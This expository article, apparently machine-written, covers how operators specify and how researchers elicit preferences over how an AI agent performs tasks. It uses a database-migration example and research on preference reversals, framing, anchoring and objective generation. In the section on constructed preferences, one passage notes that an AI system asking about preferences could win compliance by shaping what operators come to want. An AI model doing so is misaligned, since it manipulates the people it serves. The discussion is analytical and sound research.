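# Eliciting operator preferences over how an AI agent does its work

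## What an operator specifies when handing work to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps to finish a task, such as repairing a program or moving a company's records to a new server. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets the task, gives the instructions and answers for the result. Operators care about both the result and how the agent gets there: how long it takes, what it spends, what it puts at risk and how often it stops to ask. A strategy preference is a preference over ways of doing a task. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out a person's preferences, whether by asking questions, offering choices between examples or observing the person. Psychologists, economists and decision analysts have studied elicitation for more than half a century, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and public policies, and much of what they found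 is relevant to the instructions people now write for agents.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operator" more narrowly, to mean those who build products on Anthropic's platform. It calls the people who use those products "users". In the wider sense, either one is an operator if they set the task and are responsible for the result.

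### The same result by different routes

In a hypothetical case, an agent must migrate a live database by copying its records to a new system and switching over to it. The agent could do this in three ways, all of which leave the records intact in the new system. In a fast migration, it copies everything at once. In a checked migration, it stops at each stage for the operator's approval. In a staged migration, it moves the records in small batches and keeps the old system running alongside the new one.

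| Strategy (invented figures) | Time | Cost | Interruptions | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 hours | $20 | 0 | 4% |
| Checked | 5 hours | $45 | 6 | 1% |
| Staged | 9 hours | $90 | 2 | 0.5% |

Each column after the first is an attribute, a measurable feature on which strategies differ. An operator who writes "migrate the database" gives the agent no reason to pick one row over another. Fast might suit a team moving an internal test system, but probably not a hospital moving its prescription records. The hospital would be right to feel badly served by an agent that chose Fast, even if no outage occurred.

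Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, measured preferences of roughly this kind. Their setting is an agent that has already done damage, for instance by installing a malicious update, and must now bring the computer back to a safe state. They write the problem as an optimisation: find the way of acting that earns the highest expected reward over the whole sequence of states and actions, on condition that the last state is safe. The condition settles what counts as success, and the reward ranks the routes to it. (The separation is not perfect, since two plans may end in different safe states.)

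To find out what the reward should contain, the researchers had 20 people with programming skills compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they identified eight attributes, including speed, side harms, likelihood of success and respect for the user's say. They then collected judgments on 1,130 pairs of plans, in which people tended to favour fast, tightly targeted plans, even if they were somewhat less thorough. The weights also varied with the situation. For example, respect for the user's say counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

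Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery involves trade-offs with no single correct answer. That may well be right, though hasty reading of long written plans would also lower kappa. In either case, a default tuned to the average rater would suit many operators poorly.

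Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on interruptions in *PrefIx*. They built a test environment on the observation that agents can complete tasks correctly and still frustrate people with constant confirmations, opaque reasoning or bad pacing. They defined 31 preference settings across 14 attributes, gave each simulated user one setting, and had language models score the resulting exchanges from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions of user experience. Agents that took account of the user's preference scored 7.6% higher on average across four models, with gains from 3.6% to 11.6%. The evidence is modest because the users were simulated and the judges were models whose scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.52 and 0.78. It does support scoring how an agent works separately from whether it completes the task correctly.

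### What operators write down

Programming offers an unusually good record of what operators specify, because many of them keep their instructions in public files. Agentic coding tools take a goal in ordinary language, break it into smaller tasks, and write and run code with little human help. At the start of a session, they load an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with directions for how the agent should behave in that project.

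Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 agent instruction files from 1,925 projects. They found testing procedures in 75.9% of the files and descriptions of the software's architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 files in four formats. Averaged across the formats, 81.2% contained do-and-don't rules, 33.6% mentioned performance and 29.9% mentioned security. The security and performance figures are about twice those in the earlier study, but the two teams sampled projects differently, so the difference may not reflect a change in habits. In both studies, each subject was missing from most files.

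In these files, "performance" means the speed of the software, not of the agent. None of the 16 categories that Shanto and colleagues used covers how long the agent may take, how much it may spend or how often it may interrupt. The do's and don'ts surely include some rules of that sort (an instruction to ask before deleting anything would be one), but operators do not seem to think that how the agent works needs its own heading.

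Operators' instructions are not always consistent. Many projects keep a separate file for each brand of agent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files in the same project and found that 62 pairs (16.1%) gave guidance that would lead agents to behave differently, though none contained outright contradictions. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while the other requires Biome, a rival tool. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but an agent that reads only one of the files cannot tell whether they are.

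### Uncovering a preference or building one

An operator may have a firm view about interruptions during the database migration but not think to include it in the instructions. Askell and colleagues call such preferences "background desiderata", implicit standards that a person might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who would not want the model to switch to a different programming language while fixing the code. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) treats the gap between what people want and what they state as a new form of the principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party acts on another's behalf. In the usual version, the agent has interests of its own. In this version, problems can arise even when it has none, because the principal cannot fully put their preferences into words.

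The operator may also have no view yet. Few people have ever weighed six interruptions against three percentage points of outage risk. When asked, they will form an opinion from whatever considerations they have in mind at the time. Decision researchers call this a constructed preference.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates the disagreement with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their own values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that people create their values when they answer. The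 first two views both assume that values exist before anyone asks about them. Slovic's review favors the third view.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, applied this to surveys that ask people what they would pay for, say, cleaner water. They argued that survey designers had been acting like archaeologists, carefully digging for a dollar value that was not there, and should instead act like architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value". Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the metaphor by asking for a "building code".

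Much of the evidence for the architects comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Gregory and colleagues describe a related experiment from 1979. Respondents judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If respondents had dollar figures in mind, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but the two groups gave almost the same multiples. A death from alcohol averaged 0.91 of the standard in the first group and 0.89 in the second, and the two groups' averages across the 34 causes correlated at 0.94.

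So the respondents had a reliable sense of which deaths were worse but apparently had no price in mind for any of them, though Gregory and colleagues allow that other explanations are possible. This suggests that the archaeologist and the architect can both be right about the same person. An operator may be sure that an outage is worse than a slow job without knowing how many extra hours they would accept to reduce the risk of an outage by one percentage point.

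Whether an operator has a settled preference also depends on experience. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Gregory and colleagues describe a range from groceries, which people can value in money because they have long practice with prices, through cars and homes, to wilderness and clean air, which they have no practice pricing. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has migrated dozens of databases probably has a settled view about outages that a plain question would uncover. But the same engineer may never have worked with an agent that asks for approval six times in an afternoon, and so may not have much of a view on how often it should ask.

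If an operator's preference forms while they are being asked about it, whoever asks helps shape it, including an AI system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the system as becoming part of the process that generates the signals it is designed to optimise. Counting satisfied preferences then cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. The simulated users in *PrefIx* avoid this problem because each was given a fixed preference for the agent to infer, which real operators may not have.

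A constructed preference can still have value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses people whose choices between pairs of answers are used to train language models. It argues that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible where the choice varies because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. The same could hold for an operator who prefers Staged to Checked three times out of four.

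### What a good answer would look like

Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking about a preference give the same ordering. Slovic compares this to finding the heavier of two objects, where the order is the same whether one puts them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighs each separately on a sliding scale. For the migration, an operator who chooses Staged over Checked directly should also be willing to pay more for Staged.

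Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options produce the same ordering. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compare it to judging which of two mountains is taller, where the answer should not depend on where the viewer stands. A 4% chance of an outage is the same as a 96% chance of no outage, so swapping one phrase for the other should not change the ranking. According to Slovic, a sizeable body of research shows that people's answers meet neither requirement.

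An operator should want elicitation to produce stable preferences and faithful guidance. A preference is stable if it stays the same when the question is repeated or asked in an equivalent form. Guidance, meaning the instructions that finally reach the agent, is faithful if it matches what the operator chooses and endorses once they understand the options. Guidance can be unfaithful even when the preference behind it is stable. For example, an operator might tick "ask me before every step" each time the form appears, then regret it after a day of interruptions. This definition of faithful doesn't assume that the operator had a preference before being asked, so it applies whether elicitation uncovers preferences or helps form them.

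### Turning preferences into a ranking

Gregory and colleagues proposed to build values with multiattribute utility theory, a method from decision analysis that breaks a judgment into parts and recombines them by rule. The simplest rule is additive:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

V is the overall value of a strategy. Each v is the strategy's score on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the attribute's value function converts levels into scores. Each w is the weight of an attribute. The weight applies to a particular range, here a drop in the chance of an outage from 4% to 0.5%, rather than to outages in general, so Gregory and colleagues insist that the range stay fixed throughout the analysis.

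With linear value functions, a strategy's score on each criterion is its distance from the worst level divided by the range from worst to best. Checked takes 5 hours, the worst time is 9 and the best is 2, so it scores (9 − 5) / (9 − 2) = 0.571 on time. If the operator gives 100 importance points to outage risk, 40 to time, 30 to interruptions and 10 to cost, each criterion's weight is its points divided by the total of 180.

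| | Outage risk | Time | Interruptions | Cost | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (rounded) | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.056 | |
| Staged | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | **0.667** |
| Checked | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.643 | **0.639** |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.444** |

Staged ranks first even though it is the slowest and most expensive, because it has the lowest outage risk and interrupts the operator much less than Checked. Fast ranks last, although it is best on every attribute except outage risk.

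The additive rule requires value independence, which means that the worth of a level on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. This condition could easily fail here. If the nine hours of Staged run into the night, its two interruptions may annoy the operator more than six would during the working day. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to check for such cases often, because a failure may point to an unlisted attribute, in this case perhaps sleep.

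Staged also leads Checked only narrowly. If the operator had given interruptions 20 points instead of 30, Checked would have led by 0.676 to 0.667. Asking a different question could plausibly change an answer by 10 points, and later sections test how much the ranking depends on how the operator was asked.

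## How the form and wording of a question change the answer

An operator might choose between two migration plans, score each plan out of ten, or name the longest delay they would accept for a lower risk of an outage. Procedure invariance requires all three answers to rank the plans the same way. Much of the evidence that the rankings often differ comes from experiments with gambles, which suit this purpose because they have only a few attributes, all numerical.

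### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal expected value, the average a bet would pay over many plays. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They called bets like the first P bets, for the high probability of winning, and bets like the second $ bets, for the large prize.

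In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Across the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported, the students chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time.

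Carelessness would not easily produce so large a gap in one direction. Indifference doesn't fit either, because students who chose the P bet reported about equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed themselves. On a four-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.10 when they reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

The type of price the experimenters asked for also mattered. In a second experiment with different bets, students named the most they would pay to play. When they had chosen the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher about half the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment, where participants named selling prices. On average, sellers asked $3.56 more than expected value for the $ bets, while buyers offered four cents less than expected value.

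In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. In 56% of the cases where they chose the P bet, they still priced the $ bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one participant who had chosen the same safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time. The participant had asked 500, 650 and 550 points for the rejected bet. This person would have seemed quite consistent if each question had been repeated without comparing the choices with the prices.

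Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people, including seven professional dealers, completed 53 games with their own money. Players chose the P bet (a high chance of a small win) over the $ bet (a low chance of a large win) 229 times, but priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10% of the time.

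The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, and for these the pattern flipped, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. In 76% of the cases where players chose the $ bet, they put the better price on the P bet. This counts against the idea that players overprice bets simply because they enjoy playing them, since that would have made these reversals less likely. The evidence is weaker for these bets because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly cases where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

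Economists had good reason to doubt these findings, because their theories assume procedure invariance. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they worked from thirteen objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for order and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, though their rate fell somewhat when another economist later placed the money at stake on the desk in front of the participants.

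Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that one of these teams reduced them. Supporters of the discovered preference hypothesis think such results show that practice brings out preferences people had all along. But an operator who fills in a settings page once gets no repetition, feedback or penalty for inconsistency.

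### Why choices and prices come apart

Let H be the bet with the high probability of winning and L the long shot, and let C_H and C_L be the prices a person names for them. In a reversal, the person chooses H over L but names a higher price for L. If each price really is the sum that the person finds exactly as good as the bet, then

C_H ~ H ≻ L ~ C_L ≻ C_H

where ≻ means "preferred to" and ~ means "as good as". The chain begins and ends with the same sum of money, so the person would have to prefer C_H to itself. Either the person's preferences run in a circle, or at least one price is not worth the same to them as the bet, in which case procedure invariance fails.

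Suppose someone chooses bet H over bet L but prices H at $4 and L at $6. Slovic's review describes a method that Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman developed in 1990 to find the cause of this mismatch. They had people compare each bet with a sum of cash between the two prices, such as $5. If the person takes L over $5 and $5 over H, their choices are circular. If they take $5 over L, they overpriced L. If they take H over $5, they underpriced H.

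Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds. "Overpricing" here means only that people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied. Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the true preference and that prices are biased.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward too little. Researchers later included this in a broader idea called scale compatibility, which says that an attribute gets more weight when it is measured in the same units as the answer. Converting other attributes into those units takes effort and can cause errors, and asking for an answer in dollars draws attention to anything already in dollars.

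When one test replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so compatibility appears to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

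A different mechanism, the prominence effect, is that people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when choosing between options than when making them equally attractive. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Of those asked to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive, a task called matching. Someone who answers that the costlier program would be as good as its rival at $40 million should reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favored the program that saved more lives.

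Tversky and colleagues proposed that people can settle a choice with a qualitative reason, such as "it saves more lives", which is easy to apply and defend. To match options, they have to decide how much money a life saved is worth. Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins found a similar divide in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). The most important attribute dominated when people made choices or judged how strongly they preferred one option, but it counted for less when they matched options or gave money equivalents. Results from rating scales fell in between.

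Slovic's review describes another case, where people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases they chose the air but priced the computer higher. The suggested reason is that people have nobler grounds for choosing clean air, while a computer makes them think of prices. Operators have to answer for results, so they may also be drawn to whichever plan is easiest to justify.

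### Judging options together or one at a time

People choosing between two options see both, while people giving a price or a rating usually consider one option by itself. Christopher Hsee isolated the effect of this difference in a 1996 study of secondhand dictionaries by asking everyone for a price. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller.

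Everyone in this study answered in dollars, so scale compatibility cannot explain the switch. Hsee proposed instead that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see the two dictionaries side by side, they can judge the number of entries too.

Joint evaluation is not always the better method. A person who buys one dictionary will use it without the other one to compare it to, and may never think about the number of entries again. Similarly, an operator experiences only the migration that actually happens.

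### Describing the same facts differently

In the best-known framing experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, people chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, the first program would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the first. The other version said that 400 people would die under the first program, and only 22% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people tend to play safe when they think about gains and to gamble when they think about losses. Many Labs, a 2014 replication project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, found the same effect at roughly half the original size.

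Attribute framing can change people's judgments with only a label, whereas risky-choice framing of this kind requires a gamble. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found in 1988 that people judged ground beef more favorably when it was labeled 75% lean than when it was labeled 25% fat. The difference shrank once people had tasted the meat. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest that each label activates different parts of what people remember about beef. They give the study's figures as 90% and 10%.

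People who respond to a frame may not be making a mistake. Weber and Johnson also discuss work by Craig McKenzie, who argues that a speaker's choice between "half full" and "half empty" can convey information. If an agent reports a 96% chance of no outage, the operator might reasonably take the phrasing as a hint that this is a good figure. But the phrasing gives no such information if the agent's designers chose it without thinking.

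In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) offer a more general account based on attention. Contrast, surprise and prominence draw attention to some features of an option and away from others that matter to the decision. They use this to explain both framing and the effects of adding options to a menu. The account is simple, but it leaves open how an operator could tell which features deserved attention.

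### What comes to mind first

Even an irrelevant number can influence an answer. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products and then named the most they would pay. Those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first answer is arbitrary but later answers are consistent with it.

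The evidence for the arbitrary part is mixed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles. A 2014 study by Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the same paper and also found a weaker effect than the original. Weber and Johnson call anchoring in judgments of this kind strong and robust, but their chapter predates both replications. A stray number would probably shift an answer by far less than forty dollars in most cases.

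Weber and Johnson add that a number on the page has little effect on people's answers unless they use it in a preliminary judgment. "Would you allow more or less than three hours?" requires such a judgment, and people who design forms often ask questions like this to be helpful.

Their own proposal, query theory, extends the idea from numbers to reasons. People work out what they want by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling the answers from memory, usually without noticing. They tend to gather the reasons on one side, for or against, before turning to the other, and the task affects which side comes first. Someone selling a house thinks first of its good points, while a buyer may begin with the faults.

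The order in which considerations come to mind matters because recalling some items temporarily suppresses their competitors. Weber and Johnson give the example of a person who has almost remembered their new telephone number, but cannot recall it at all after a clerk reads out the old one. In the same way, the considerations people think of first reduce how many of the others they recall.

People who own a coffee mug typically ask for at least twice as much money to give it up as others would accept instead of receiving one. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan found that changing the order in which people listed their reasons could eliminate this difference. Because the experimenters controlled the order, this is better evidence that order affects the price than the finding that sellers and buyers think of different things.

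The evidence is weaker for another of Weber and Johnson's examples, that people think of an option's merits when choosing it and its drawbacks when rejecting it. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, did not reproduce the best-known experiment on choosing and rejecting.

Asking a question may also change what people do later. Weber and Johnson cite studies in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

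### One migration question asked six ways

Suppose the operator cares most about outage risk and has to choose between Fast, which takes two hours with a 4% chance of an outage, and Staged, which takes nine hours with a 0.5% chance. None of the experiments described so far involved AI agents, so the effects on the operator's answer shown in this table are inferences.

| Question or statement put to the operator | Mechanism | Likely pull |
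|---|---|---|
| "Fast or Staged?" | Prominence: the most important attribute settles the choice | Toward Staged |
| "How long could Staged take before Fast was just as good?" | Matching weakens prominence, and an answer in hours gives time more weight | Toward Fast |
| "Score Staged from 1 to 10," with no other plan in view | Separate evaluation: nine hours is easier to judge alone than a 0.5% risk | Against Staged |
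| "Fast has a 96% chance of no outage." | Attribute framing | Toward Fast |
| "Would you wait more than three hours? What is your limit?" | Anchoring on an arbitrary number | Toward Fast |
| "What could go wrong? And what would you gain from finishing early?" | Query order: risks come to mind first | Toward Staged |

The strength of these pulls is unknown, but with the weights used earlier, Staged led Checked so narrowly that even a weak pull could reverse their order. Fast was so far behind that only a much stronger pull would put it first.

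### Ratings and rankings of AI outputs

AI developers met the same problem when they began collecting judgments to train language models. They can ask people to rate each response separately or to say which of two responses is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. The order implied by the ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 7, disagreed with the direct comparisons on about 59% of the pairs.

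That figure overstates the conflict between the two methods. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time, which is still a lot, since chance alone would give half.

Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen gave the rankings, so some of the disagreement between the two must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's ranking matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to their table of ratings against rankings gives about 63%. Changing the form of the question therefore seems to have reduced agreement no more than changing the person did. The comparison is rough because pooled answers from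 three people should be steadier than one person's, so the form may well have had some effect.

Bansal and colleagues' test with an AI judge avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated and ranked responses in 42,000 comparisons, and its ratings and rankings disagreed 58% of the time. Most of these disagreements again involved ties, and outright contradictions made up 8.9% of the total. Bansal and colleagues also compared scores given to two responses together with scores given to each separately. These disagreed in 58% of 500 pairs, even though both methods used the same 1-to-7 scale. This is the same problem as with the dictionaries, but the results give little indication of which qualities were hard to judge alone.

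The form of the question also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems to pick the best of 64 responses, one using ratings and the other using rankings. When people compared the results in pairs, the rankings system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings system by 5.3. When people rated the results, the rankings system improved by 4.3 points and the ratings system by 5. A system may therefore score higher partly because the evaluation uses the same form of question as its training data.

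Later work gives some reasons to prefer comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had people judge aesthetics by comparing pairs and by scoring single items on a five-point scale. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. People also used the scale very differently. One person's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove much of this variation because people don't have to decide what a 4 means.

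*GenArena* (2026) found a much larger advantage for comparisons when AI models judged images. Rankings built from pairwise verdicts correlated at 0.86 with human preferences, against 0.36 for rankings built from single scores. But the human preferences came from LMArena, a site where people vote between two outputs. As in Bansal and colleagues' evaluations, the method that matched the form of the test did best.

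Comparisons can also produce a winner where there is hardly any preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, and on many questions with almost no gap in scores, their verdicts changed from one run to the next. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied AI judges of speech and found only a weak relation between scores and pairwise verdicts on the same items. It also warns that a judge's tendency to favor whichever item comes first or second can look like a real preference unless researchers average over both orders.

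*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparisons are more open than scores to bias toward longer answers and can produce circular preferences. A comparison also leaves out strength of preference. If an operator picks Staged over Checked, we learn which one they prefer but not whether the difference matters to them. Scoring both might show that they barely care, if they use the scale consistently.

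### What the effects prove about preferences

Whether these effects mean that operators have no preferences until someone asks depends on the sense in which preferences are "constructed". Caleb Warren, Peter McGraw and Leaf Van Boven distinguish two senses in *Values and preferences* (2011): a preference can change with the context, or the person can calculate it while deciding. They argue that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, since context affects nearly every part of a judgment. How far a preference is constructed in the second sense depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

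Preference reversals and framing effects are direct evidence of the first sense. They show that the answer changes with the question, which could happen even if a person had a fixed preference and each question distorted it differently. Query theory is a claim about the second sense, because it describes the steps of the calculation. Experiments by Simon et al. (2007) also bear on the second sense, since they suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. An operator's confidence just after choosing a plan may therefore be a poor guide to what they will want next month.

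The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that his field had taken the idea that preferences are constructed too far. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) explains and largely supports this view. Simonson proposed that people also have inherent preferences, "stable preference components or dispositions" that exist before anyone tests them. On this account, much of the evidence for construction reflects the difficulty of judging absolute amounts, because people who cannot tell whether a number is good rely on whatever comparison is available. This explains the results with dictionaries and arbitrary anchors well. It also fits the beef experiment, where tasting the meat gave people a better basis for judgment than the label.

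Kivetz and colleagues think people have general dispositions, such as toward speed or comfort, and work out what these imply for a particular product when they encounter it. They also point out that several effects cited as evidence that preferences are constructed presuppose some prior preference. For example, a seller can attract buyers to a product by adding a decoy, a third option that is clearly worse than that product. The decoy can only work if people already recognize it as worse.

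One way to combine the two views is a formula from Tversky and Simonson that Kivetz and colleagues discuss:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here x is an option and S is the set of options on offer. The term v(x) is the option's value regardless of context, g(x, S) is the value it gains or loses from the other options, and θ sets how much the context affects the person's ranking. If θ is zero, the person has the fixed list of values that traditional economics assumes. We cannot tell from a single answer how much each term contributed, and Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently hard to test whether a given choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference.

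James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* that constructed preferences can be stable and that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. The first point seems right, because an engineer who works out the answer the same way every time will give the same answer every time, even with no stored preference. For someone eliciting preferences, whether a preference is called constructed or inherent then matters less than which parts of an answer stay the same when the question changes.

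The direction of a preference appears to be its most stable part, as it was when people ranked causes of death without having a price for any of them. An operator comparing two plans side by side will almost certainly reject one that is slower, more expensive and riskier, however the question is worded. The order of Staged and Checked is much less stable, because each has advantages that the operator has to weigh against the other's.

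## How the choice of attributes changes what seems to matter

An operator can only weigh Staged against Checked on the attributes listed. Under the additive rule, leaving an attribute off the list is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the operator in the migration example forgets about interruptions but gives everything else the same importance points as before. Checked then scores 0.767, Staged 0.667 and Fast 0.333. Staged came first when the list was complete, so the omission changes the top-scoring plan to Checked, which interrupts the operator most.

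### What people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list what they want from an important decision. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA program. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them and marked which of those they had already written down.

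The 62 students who completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives on the master list, but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. About four of each student's top ten came only from the list, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five. Another 70 students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had missed the objective they ranked first.

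More time to think did not solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to draw up their lists, with a reminder partway through. They still thought of fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked (6.8 out of 14.8). They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

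In the first study, students who wrote short lists did not go on to tick more new objectives than the others, which suggests that lack of effort doesn't explain what they left out. A more plausible explanation is that reading the master list made some objectives seem important, as the idea of constructed preferences would suggest. Bond and colleagues partly tested this by adding an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, which students gave an average rating of only 2.9. So the students were not approving everything they read, though some objectives may still have begun to matter to them only when they saw the list. Guidance based on such objectives could still be faithful.

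Keeney found the same thing in a real company when he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software for about an hour each, asking about categories such as customers, shareholders and society. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14, and only one had named more than half. When the operator is an organisation, asking one person will probably miss many of its objectives.

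Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Their results still suggest caution in reading operators' instructions. Most of the instruction files in the studies described earlier did not mention security, but many of the people who wrote them would probably select it if it appeared on a list.

### Prompts that bring out more

To find out why people miss so many objectives, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, sorted the objectives on each master list into four categories and reanalysed their earlier data. In the first study, students had thought of 2.60 objectives on average in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, whereas an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36 respectively. Their thinking was too narrow, because it favoured some categories over others, and too shallow,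 because they missed many objectives even in their best category.

The researchers then asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and gave them a chance to add more. The first lists averaged 6.4 objectives. Each student saw one of six prompts, five of which began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

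| Prompt | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 86.7% |
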